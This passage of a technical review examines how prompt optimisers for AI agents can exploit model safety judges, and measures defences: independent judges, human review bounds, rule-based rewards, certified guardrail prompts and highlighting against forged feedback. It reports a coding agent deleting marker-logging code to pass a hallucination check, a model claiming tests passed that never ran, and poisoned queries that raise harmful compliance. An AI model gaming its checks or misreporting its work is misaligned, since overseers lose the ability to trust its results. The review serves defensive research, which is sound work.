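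To check for family bias, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 12 held-out tasks. The gain was 0.129 under Claude and 0.069 under the original judges. This gives no sign that the improvement depended on OpenAI's judges, but 12 tasks is a very small sample. In the 500-task results, the change per task had a standard deviation of about 0.32. If these 12 tasks varied as much, their average gain would have a standard error of about 0.09, so neither gain is clearly different from zero. The paper's conclusion that the improvement "is not an artifact of the judges' provider family" is too firm.

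The link check is better evidence of a real change, because it records whether a cited address exists in the document collection, and persuasive wording can't alter that. On 200 held-out tasks, this part of the score rose from 0.827 to 0.913. The optimiser was maximising it too, so it isn't an independent measure, but at least some of the gain came from citations that anyone can look up.

One of the researchers also labelled 48 pairs of claims and citations without seeing the judges' decisions, and the reported agreement figures cover 45 of them. The original judge agreed with the researcher on 80.0% of pairs about whether the source supported the claim (kappa 0.60). In seven of its nine errors, it was too lenient and accepted a source that was close to the topic but did not support the claim. It agreed on 77.8% of pairs about relevance, and was too strict in all ten errors. Claude agreed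 with the researcher more often on relevance (91.1%) but equally often on support (80.0%).

This spot-check gives a rough idea of how often the judges err, but the paper doesn't separate the results by prompt, so we can't tell whether they err more often on reports written under the optimised prompt. A judge exploit would show up as a rise in wrongly accepted citations after optimisation.

### Itemised feedback and a single score

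Lumer and colleagues also varied the feedback given to the reflector. When it received comments on each part of the score, the optimised prompts gained an average of 0.075 on 120 held-out tasks, compared with a loss of 0.021 when it received only one overall number. The searches that used a single number either accepted no new prompt or chose one that did worse on held-out tasks.

The paper calls itemised feedback the "causal ingredient" of transfer, but each average comes from two searches. Removing the comments may also hurt GEPA more than it would hurt a score-based optimiser such as MIPROv2.

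This experiment tested transfer to new tasks but not to a new judge, because the verifier that guided the searches with itemised feedback also scored the held-out tasks. The paper defines its "gaming gap" as the gain on selection tasks minus the gain on held-out tasks, but wording that misled the judge equally on every task would raise both gains and leave the gap at zero. The experiment therefore doesn't show that itemised feedback protects against judge exploits.

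### Comparing two optimisers

Some studies rescore the results of two optimisers without comparing either with the starting prompt. Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025) describe PDO, which selects prompts by having a judge compare their outputs in pairs, in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*. In tests on search-engine questions, Meta's Llama 3.3 both chose the prompts and gave the final scores, from 1 to 5. To check whether this had favoured PDO, they had four other models rescore the saved outputs of ten PDO prompts and ten prompts from a rival optimiser, SPO.

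PDO led SPO by 0.18 points with Llama as the judge, 0.12 with Mistral Large, 0.19 with GPT-4o, 0.20 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.09 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. All the judges scored the same saved outputs, so differences between judges could not come from the task model answering differently. The result suggests that PDO's lead was real. But SPO also chooses prompts using a model's verdicts, so an exploit that both optimisers had found would raise both scores and would not show in the difference between them.

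Ten volunteers then compared pairs of outputs for 20 examples on which Llama had scored the two outputs differently. The volunteers did not know which optimiser had produced each output. On average, 87% of them preferred the output that Llama had scored higher.

Results were less favourable on tasks with known answers. On a set of geometry problems, the prompt chosen by the judge reached 59.8% accuracy, while the one chosen from the same candidates by accuracy on development questions reached 71.2%. When two prompts led to different answers on these problems, Llama picked the right answer only 59% of the time, compared with 87% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Llama erred mainly because it couldn't solve the problems, and using a more capable judge largely fixed that.

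*Gradient-Guided Multi-Judge Prompt Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents GMPO, a method that uses three models as "judges" to select prompts. Each judge calculates how improbable the reference answer is under a candidate prompt, rather than giving a verdict. The optimiser puts these results on a common scale and keeps the prompt with the lowest average. Average accuracy on maths and reasoning was 84.22% with three models and 83.61% with one, a small difference that the paper reports without error bars. Its safety test measures how well optimised prompts make a model comply with harmful requests, so it provides no evidence of safer behaviour.

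GMPO's results on open-ended instructions show that correcting a judge's scores can matter as much as replacing the judge. GPT-4 Turbo preferred a rival optimiser's answers to the reference answers 51.49% of the time, and GMPO's 48.58% of the time. After a correction for answer length, GMPO was ahead, with 45.56% to the rival's 42.57%.

### When several judges are better than one

Suppose that three judges each miss 10% of unsafe runs, and a majority vote decides. If their errors are independent, the majority misses a run when exactly two judges miss it or when all three do:

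3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

If all three miss the same runs, the majority still misses 10%. Real judges fall between these cases. Suppose the three behave like a single judge on 60% of runs and independently on the rest. The correlation between any two judges' errors is then 0.6, and the majority misses

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2.8% = 7.1%.

A correlation of 0.6 is realistic. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two replies. On a general benchmark, the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60. A common formula converts this into an effective number of judges:

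n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. With n = 3 and ρ = 0.60, n_eff is about 1.4. This describes how much independent information the votes contain and doesn't predict the majority's accuracy. On the safety pairs, the three judges were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority was right only 68% of the time.

On the general benchmark, using judges from different companies did not reduce the correlation between their errors, which was 0.42 for frontier judges from different providers and 0.40 for three of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a frontier judge and a smaller open-weight judge was only 0.07. Adding five of these weaker judges to six frontier judges raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.88 to 3.83. But weaker judges also make more errors, and the mixed panel's majority vote was right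 91.5% of the time, slightly below the 93.3% for the three frontier judges from different companies.

Larger panels have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, taking the majority of 100 human labels as the correct answer. The judges were so correlated that the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. On one dataset, the panel was right 77.7% of the time and its best member 84.2%. On the main dataset, the judges were wrong 9.1% of the time even when all nine agreed. Established methods for weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

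How the program combines the verdicts also affects how much an optimiser can gain. If the program averages them, wording that misleads one judge out of three raises the score by a third of a point on every affected run. If it takes a majority, the same wording helps only when another judge also misses the run. If all three judges must pass a run, the wording helps only when both the others miss it, but more safe runs fail. If each judge wrongly flags 5% of safe runs independently, 14.3% of safe runs fail under this rule.

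An ensemble works best when its members make different mistakes, as the judges in the wrapper experiments did. But none of these correlations was measured on optimised text. An optimiser that maximises a majority vote selects for runs that at least two judges wrongly pass, so the correlation between the judges' errors may rise during the search. Developers should measure it again on the final prompt's runs, using human labels.

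### A judge kept out of the loop

An ensemble of judges inside the loop changes which prompts the optimiser favours, while a judge outside the loop tests the result. The outside judge should not affect which prompts survive, and the reflector should never see its comments. Xiong and colleagues followed this approach when they scored HASTE's final harness with a guard model that had not judged safety during the search.

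The simplest procedure is to save the runs of both the starting prompt and the final prompt, then have the outside judge score all of them. The developer should compare the two gains and not the two final scores, since one judge may be stricter throughout:

excess gain = gain under the search judge − gain under the outside judge.

In the worked example, prompt B raised the search judge's score from 81.0 to 84.8. If the paragraph about safeguards did not change an outside judge's score, the excess gain would be the full 3.8 points. A large excess gain is a reason to read the runs. But if the paragraph wrongly raised both judges' scores by the same amount, the excess gain would be zero, so a small excess gain does not rule out a shared weakness. The judges may also disagree because their rubrics differ, so it helps to give both the same definition of unsafe behaviour.

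For an outside judge, making different errors from the judge used in optimisation matters more than having the highest accuracy. A developer could choose another type of model, such as a guard model to check a chat model's scores, or show the outside judge only the agent's tool calls and their results, without its remarks.

The outside judge stays separate from the search only while the developer uses it sparingly. If the search produces 50 prompts and the developer deploys the one that the outside judge scores highest, that judge has become part of the search. The same thing happens more slowly if the developer rejects a prompt because of the judge's score and starts again. After several such rounds, the developer needs another judge or human reviewers.

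### Reading the runs that the judge passed

Human review can find errors that all the model judges share, but people can read only a small sample, so it matters which runs they read. Khan and colleagues read only Enmo Safety's recorded failures, but reviewers looking for judge exploits have to read runs scored as passes.

They also need passed runs from both prompts, because a review of prompt B alone would find some errors but couldn't show that the new wording had caused them. In the worked example, the judge passes 81 of the 100 runs under the starting prompt, one of which is unsafe (1.2%). Under prompt B it passes an average of 84.8, of which 4.8 are unsafe (5.7%). An 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between these two rates requires roughly 260 passed runs from each prompt.

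A smaller sample of the runs that the judge failed completes the picture, because the developer can then estimate the true unsafe rate:

unsafe rate = (share failed × share of those truly unsafe) + (share passed × share of those truly unsafe).

For prompt B, this is 15.2% × 100% + 84.8% × 5.7%, or 20%. The starting prompt also gives 20%, so the estimate would show that the agent's behaviour had not changed.

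Reviewers should decide before they see the judge's verdict, which participants in the PAPILLON check saw first. They also should not know which prompt produced a run, though this is harder to arrange when the optimised prompt adds a recognisable paragraph to every record. A developer could remove the agent's closing remarks, or have reviewers decide from the actions before reading the remarks, because reassuring remarks may mislead people as well as models.

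At least two people should label some of the same runs. With a single reviewer, as in Lumer and colleagues' spot-check, nobody can tell whether a disagreement is the judge's mistake or the reviewer's. When unsafe runs are rare, kappa is a better measure than raw agreement. If two reviewers each mark a random 5% of runs unsafe, they will agree on 90.5% of runs without sharing any idea of what is unsafe. The relevance judge in the research-agent study agreed with the human label 77.8% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.23, because so many sources were relevant that chance alone would have produced about 71% agreement. Reviewers should discuss their disagreements only after recording their first labels, because frequent disagreement may mean that the definition of unsafe behaviour is unclear.

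### What a clean sample can prove

Suppose reviewers read n randomly chosen passed runs and find none unsafe. The true share of unsafe runs among the passes could still be above zero. If that share is p, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n.

| Passed runs read, none unsafe | Upper bound on the unsafe share |
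|---|---|
| 48 | 6.1% |
| 57 | 5.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a reader checked all 57 of the office assistant's passed runs and found nothing wrong, the upper bound on the share of passed runs that are unsafe would be about 5% for similar tasks. That would barely rule out an exploit as large as the 5.7% in the example of prompt B. With 300 clean runs, the bound would be about 1%, which would clearly rule it out. Even that would give little assurance about an agent that handles a million tasks a month, because a 1% rate would mean thousands of unsafe runs.

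In the research-agent study, the reviewer and the judge disagreed on nine of 45 labelled pairs, so the study's 48 pairs are not a clean sample of this kind. The disagreement rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 34%. A sample of this size is large enough to show that a judge makes many mistakes, but too small to measure a change of a few percentage points.

These bounds also assume that the reviewers recognise every unsafe run. If they notice only half, a clean sample of 300 gives an upper bound of about 2%. Developers can test this by mixing in runs known to be unsafe and counting how many the reviewers catch. The sample must also resemble the tasks the agent will face, since 300 clean runs of routine office work reveal very little about payment fraud. If one kind of harm matters much more than the rest, the developer should sample it separately, and each category then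 needs its own 300 runs for a 1% bound.

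## Loops that limit the judge's authority

A second judge or a human reviewer usually becomes involved only after the optimiser has chosen its prompt. A developer can also limit what the judge decides during the search. The score can come from recorded events, a statistical test can decide which prompts qualify, and the loop can control what text reaches the reflector as feedback. Wahi's PROCTOR partly limited the judge's role, but its pass rate often still came from a model judge.

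None of the studies below ran the same safety search with and without a model judge, so they show how limits on the judge's authority work, but not how many judge exploits those limits prevent.

### A reward computed from the environment

Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvolve*, ran a safety search whose rewards involve no model's opinion. Language models wrote small simulated environments in Python, each with a user request, some tools and a state that a program can inspect. After each run, a rule-based program called a verifier checks the tool calls, the tools' outputs and the final answer. It gives a utility score U for completing the user's task and a safety score S for avoiding the harm, and it penalises invalid tool calls. The reward depends on the kind of task:

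clean task: U

malicious request: S

injected instruction: 0.25U + 0.5S + 0.25(U × S)

Suppose the office assistant has to summarise an inbox in which one email contains an instruction to forward the payroll file. If both scores are 0 or 1, the assistant gets 1 for writing the summary without forwarding the file, 0.5 for doing neither task, and 0.25 for doing both. Prompt B's paragraph about safeguards would probably add nothing to the score, because S depends on whether the harm occurred. An assistant that refused everything would get full marks on malicious requests, half marks on tasks with injected instructions and nothing on clean tasks, so the test set needs enough clean tasks for over-refusal to lower the overall score substantially.

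The search can edit two parts of the harness: a safety prompt, and a bank of skills, which are short written procedures that the harness retrieves for each task. A language model reads summaries of earlier runs and proposes a change to one of the two, while the tools, the verifier and the reward stay fixed. The old and new harnesses then attempt the same tasks, and the new one replaces the old only if

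average reward(new) ≥ average reward(old) + margin

and the edit also passes a regression gate. The gate rejects an edit that lets new attacks succeed, increases the use of tools for malicious requests, or causes large losses on ordinary tasks, however much the average improves. Enmo Safety's gate had no margin, and one item out of 90 was enough to admit an edit.

In ten rounds, the gate accepted five changes to the skill bank, which grew from 26 entries to 47. Many of the new skills concern competence more than caution. One is an instruction to look up a unique identifier when a booking tool rejects a request as ambiguous, instead of repeating the request. The accepted changes mostly reduced unnecessary questions and runs that stopped early, and slightly increased the number of safe but incomplete runs.

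### The harness's share of the improvement

After evolving the harness, Mao and colleagues trained the agent's weights with the same rule-based reward. Only the harness evolution counts as prompt optimisation in this report, so its effect needs to be separated from that of the weight training. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba. AgentHarm measures how far agents comply with harmful requests, and AgentDojo measures whether they obey instructions planted in tool outputs.

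| | AgentHarm: harm score | AgentHarm: score on harmless tasks | AgentDojo: attacks that succeed (%) | AgentDojo: tasks completed under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 56.45 | 83.09 | 2.37 | 60.04 |
| Weight training, original harness | 63.82 | 85.30 | 1.77 | 26.48 |
| Evolved prompt only | 43.49 | 83.88 | 1.27 | 58.17 |
| Evolved skills only | 16.80 | 77.46 | 0.92 | 60.72 |
| Evolved skills and weight training | 12.27 | 71.31 | 0.79 | 56.77 |

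The full method cut the harm score from 56.45 to 12.27 and successful attacks from 2.37% to 0.79%. The evolved skills produced about nine-tenths of each reduction before any training. With a second model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the skills alone cut the harm score from 34.96 to 15.17, and training left it almost unchanged at 15.47. Training did raise that model's refusals of harmful requests from 23% to 72% and its score on harmless tasks from 50.54 to 63.43.

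A rule-based reward can also lead to bad results. In training with the original harness, the verifier's reward was the same, but the AgentHarm harm score rose and the share of AgentDojo tasks completed under attack fell by more than half. A model trained on the verifier's rewards may still learn habits that do harm outside the simulated environments.

The headline figures come from a skill bank that stayed fixed during training, although Mao and colleagues attribute their results to the harness and the weights evolving together. When the skill bank kept changing, Qwen3.5-4B's harm score was 27.02 instead of 12.27, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct's was 41.04 instead of 15.47. Mao and colleagues conclude that continual updates need stronger gates. Qwen3.5-4B also lost nearly 12 points on AgentHarm's harmless tasks, about half of that loss before training, so their claim that safety improved without a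 loss of capability is too strong.

### How the final benchmarks were scored

Rules determined the reward and the acceptance decisions, but they may not have determined the final benchmark scores. Mao and colleagues define attack success, refusal and task completion as measures taken from run records, but they do not name the grader behind the AgentHarm scores. GPT-4o judged that benchmark in SHE, which involved some of the same researchers, so a model may also have assigned the scores behind the fall from 56.45 to 12.27.

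Even then, a judge exploit probably wouldn't explain most of the fall. The search never received scores from the benchmark's grader, so it could have found that grader's weaknesses only by chance. Much of the improvement came with a rise in refusals from 29% to 84%. Counting any harmful tool calls the agent made after refusing would show whether those refusals were real.

Another concern is that the template for the agent's instructions has fields for the task type ("clean", "injection" or "query") and the type of attack. If these fields held the true labels during the benchmark runs, the agent had information about which requests were harmful that no deployed agent would have. Repeating the tests with the fields blank would show how much they affect the results.

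On a third benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the success rate of attacks through tool outputs fell from 10.5% to 0.5%, but attacks placed directly in the user's request still succeeded 71.9% of the time, down from 89.3%.

### Certifying a guardrail's prompt

A statistical test can limit the judge's errors without replacing the judge. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, optimised the judge's own prompts rather than an agent's. The judge is a chat model that blocks or allows each message or reply. The developer sets α, the largest acceptable share of missed attacks, and δ, the acceptable chance that the certificate of meeting that limit is wrong (10% in the experiments). The aim is to allow as many harmless items as possible within those limits.

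The simpler of two procedures, Certified Prompt Search (CPS), works as follows:

1. Divide the labelled items into training, certification and test sets.
2. Run GEPA on 20 random samples of the training items, to get 20 prompts.
3. Run each prompt on the certification items and count the attacks it misses.
4. Calculate an upper bound on each prompt's true miss rate.
5. Discard prompts whose bound exceeds α, and choose the remaining prompt that allows the most harmless items. If no prompts remain, return none.

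If a prompt misses k of m attacks, its upper bound is the miss rate r that satisfies

P(k or fewer misses in m attacks, if the true rate is r) = δ / 20.

Dividing δ by 20 makes the bounds simultaneous, so the chance that any of the 20 is too low is at most δ. This deals with the winner's curse, because testing more prompts makes the requirement stricter for each of them. The stricter requirement is much harder to meet when data are scarce. The Deepset dataset, for example, had 149 attacks for certification. To be certified at a limit of 10%, a single prompt could miss up to nine of them, but each of 20 prompts could miss only five. CPS found no prompt that met the limit on that dataset.

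The other procedure, CRISP, uses certification results to guide further rewriting. In each round, a model rewrites a certified prompt to allow more harmless items and an uncertified one to catch more attacks, using examples only from the training set. Repeated tests on the same held-out attacks would normally turn them into a dev split, so a program rations what the search can learn from them:

- It first calculates a bound from the training items, and a prompt that fails there never reaches the held-out attacks.
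- If the held-out bound is lower than the training bound, the program releases only the training bound.
- Otherwise it releases a rounded held-out figure with a safety margin and charges this to a limited budget. The search stops when the budget runs out.

The table shows test results (in per cent) for GPT-4o mini as the judge on BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions hidden in documents.

| Prompt | Attacks missed | Harmless items allowed |
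|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 60 | 90 |
| GEPA | 33 | 90 |
| MIPROv2 | 37 | 88 |
| ProTeGi | 19 | 80 |
| CPS, 10% limit | 6 | 84 |
| CPS, 20% limit | 12 | 86 |
| CRISP, 10% limit | 2 | 58 |
| CRISP, 20% limit | 11 | 86 |

GEPA, MIPROv2 and ProTeGi maximised average accuracy, an objective that does not favour catching attacks over allowing harmless items. CPS also selected from 20 GEPA prompts instead of one. Some of its advantage over GEPA therefore comes from the different objective and the larger pool of prompts.

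Across 12 combinations of judge, prompt-injection dataset and limit, CPS certified a prompt in eight and CRISP in all 12. Every certified prompt stayed within its limit on the test items. Jawad and colleagues also made 50 new splits of BIPIA. CRISP found a prompt in 49 of the 50 trials with a 20% limit and in all 50 with a 30% limit, and every prompt it found stayed within its limit.

A certified prompt isn't necessarily the best one available. In a test on leaked system prompts, MIPROv2 missed 6% of the leaks and allowed 65% of harmless replies, slightly better on both counts than CRISP (8% and 60%). The test's limit on missed leaks was 30%, which would be far too high for an assistant with access to payments.

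The certificate also covers only single attempts by attacks like those in the data. When attackers could try up to 100 variants of each of 30 attacks, the miss rate reached 80% for the GEPA prompt but stayed at or below 7% for the CRISP prompt with the 10% limit. But this CRISP prompt blocked 42% of harmless items in the main test.

### Labels for every new run

The statistical bound applies to disagreement with the labels, so a bad prompt can receive a valid certificate if the labels are wrong. Wahi's conversion program wrongly labelled the agreement compliant, so CPS would treat it as harmless and favour a prompt that allowed it.

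Jawad and colleagues took most of their labels from public datasets. In BIPIA, an item counts as an attack because the dataset's creators inserted an instruction, so the label is hard to dispute. Two people checked the labels for generated examples of leaked system prompts. Many questions about agents' actions, such as whether a vague request gave permission to delete a file, are harder to label.

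Certifying an agent's prompt would also need many more labels. A guardrail reads the same messages under every prompt, so one set of labels serves all 20 candidates. An agent produces new runs under each prompt, so the 903 attacks that BIPIA provides for certification would become 18,060 runs, each needing a label for whether it ended safely. If the safety judge supplied those labels, the certificate would cover only the judge score, and prompt B could pass. Logs can supply labels cheaply where the harm leaves a trace, but human labels are affordable for only a few finalists.

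A developer might instead certify a safety judge and then use it to score an agent's prompts. But the certificate assumes that future items resemble the certification data, and the optimiser would soon break that assumption by changing how the transcripts of the agent's runs read.

### Text that poses as feedback

The language model that reads the scores and writes the next prompt can mistake other text for feedback, even when the scores are sound. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) tested this as an attack from outside. Their attacker can submit queries that the optimiser will use but has no access to the model's weights or the scoring system. The experiments used the TextGrad optimiser with GPT-4.1, and a reward model scored the replies for helpfulness, so the results are direct evidence about prompt optimisers but not about safety judges.

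Harmful queries alone did not make the model less safe. It complied with 7% of harmful test requests at the start and with at most 5% at any later step. When the queries also contained text that imitated genuine scores, the highest rate was 30%. When only a tenth of the queries were poisoned, the rate still rose from 8% to 18%. An attacker who controlled the real score could raise the rate to 54%. These figures are peaks over 50 steps, so a developer who stopped at a typical step would probably see a smaller effect.

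The defence, called highlighting, marks where each user's query begins and ends so that the optimiser can distinguish it from real feedback. Highlighting cut the peak rate under the forged-score attack from 30% to 15% without lowering the average helpfulness score. However, 15% was still twice the starting rate, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that highlighting does not fully prevent the attack.

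Forged feedback, unlike a judge exploit, involves someone outside the loop trying to corrupt it. Prompt B needs no attacker and no forged score, so marking the boundaries of the queries would not help. One of the experiments also shows harm without forged text, with the peak rate rising from 8% to 27% when the reward model scored correctness instead of helpfulness. The queries were still harmful, but the optimiser was following a real score that gave less weight to safety.

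The two problems could occur together in an agent's records, because the traces that GEPA's reflector reads may contain a web page or email that a stranger wrote. Highlighting would be an easy precaution, as would always taking the score for accepting prompts directly from the scoring program and never from text in a trace.

### A rule-based check that an agent disabled

Fixed rules can also fail when the search can change the evidence they use. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code, tests each new version and builds an archive of them, without changing the underlying model's weights. The search covers far more than a prompt and did not use a safety judge, so it is only indirectly relevant to prompt optimisers.

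In a side experiment, the researchers tried to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In very long conversations, the model tended to write a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text instead of running the tool. In one case it wrote that six software tests had passed when none had run.

To detect imitated tool calls, the agent's code added special markers to the log whenever a tool really ran. A separate program then searched the model's own text for the same markers, since their presence there would mean the model was imitating a call. The researchers told the agent not to change the markers and hid the checking functions from it. Each version of the agent attempted three tasks, with a maximum average score of 2.

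One version reached the perfect score after only two modifications by removing the code that logged the markers. The detection program then had nothing to find, but the underlying fault remained. Another version scored 1.67 by legitimate means. Zhang and colleagues report that such hacking happened more often when the agent could see the checking functions, but they give no rates.

The detection program worked as written, but it failed because it depended on markers produced by code that the agent could edit. The failure involved no persuasive wording. SafeEvolve prevents this by allowing edits only to the safety prompt and the skills, while its verifier checks what happened in the simulated environment. The office assistant's mail server log is likewise reliable as long as the assistant can't edit it.

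Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* advises users of AlphaEvolve, Google's system for evolving programs against a score, to keep the scoring code in a separate file that the model can't see and to validate the winning programs on held-out data after the experiment. The page presents these as good practice and gives no measurements. Neither would have been enough in the marker case, because the checking functions were already hidden and a version that logs no markers would also pass on new tasks.

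In the same guidance, Google Cloud warns that an optimiser may break a constraint if the penalty is smaller than the gain elsewhere. It suggests making the penalty much larger and, if that fails, adding an explicit instruction that solutions which break the constraint are invalid. SafeEvolve's regression gate is stricter, because no gain in average reward can offset a newly successful attack.

A further recommendation, to check that code outside the evolvable part has not changed, fits the marker case better. If the logging code had been in a protected part, a simple text comparison would have revealed its removal. Developers who must leave such code editable could run one known tool call under each new version and confirm that its markers appear in the log.
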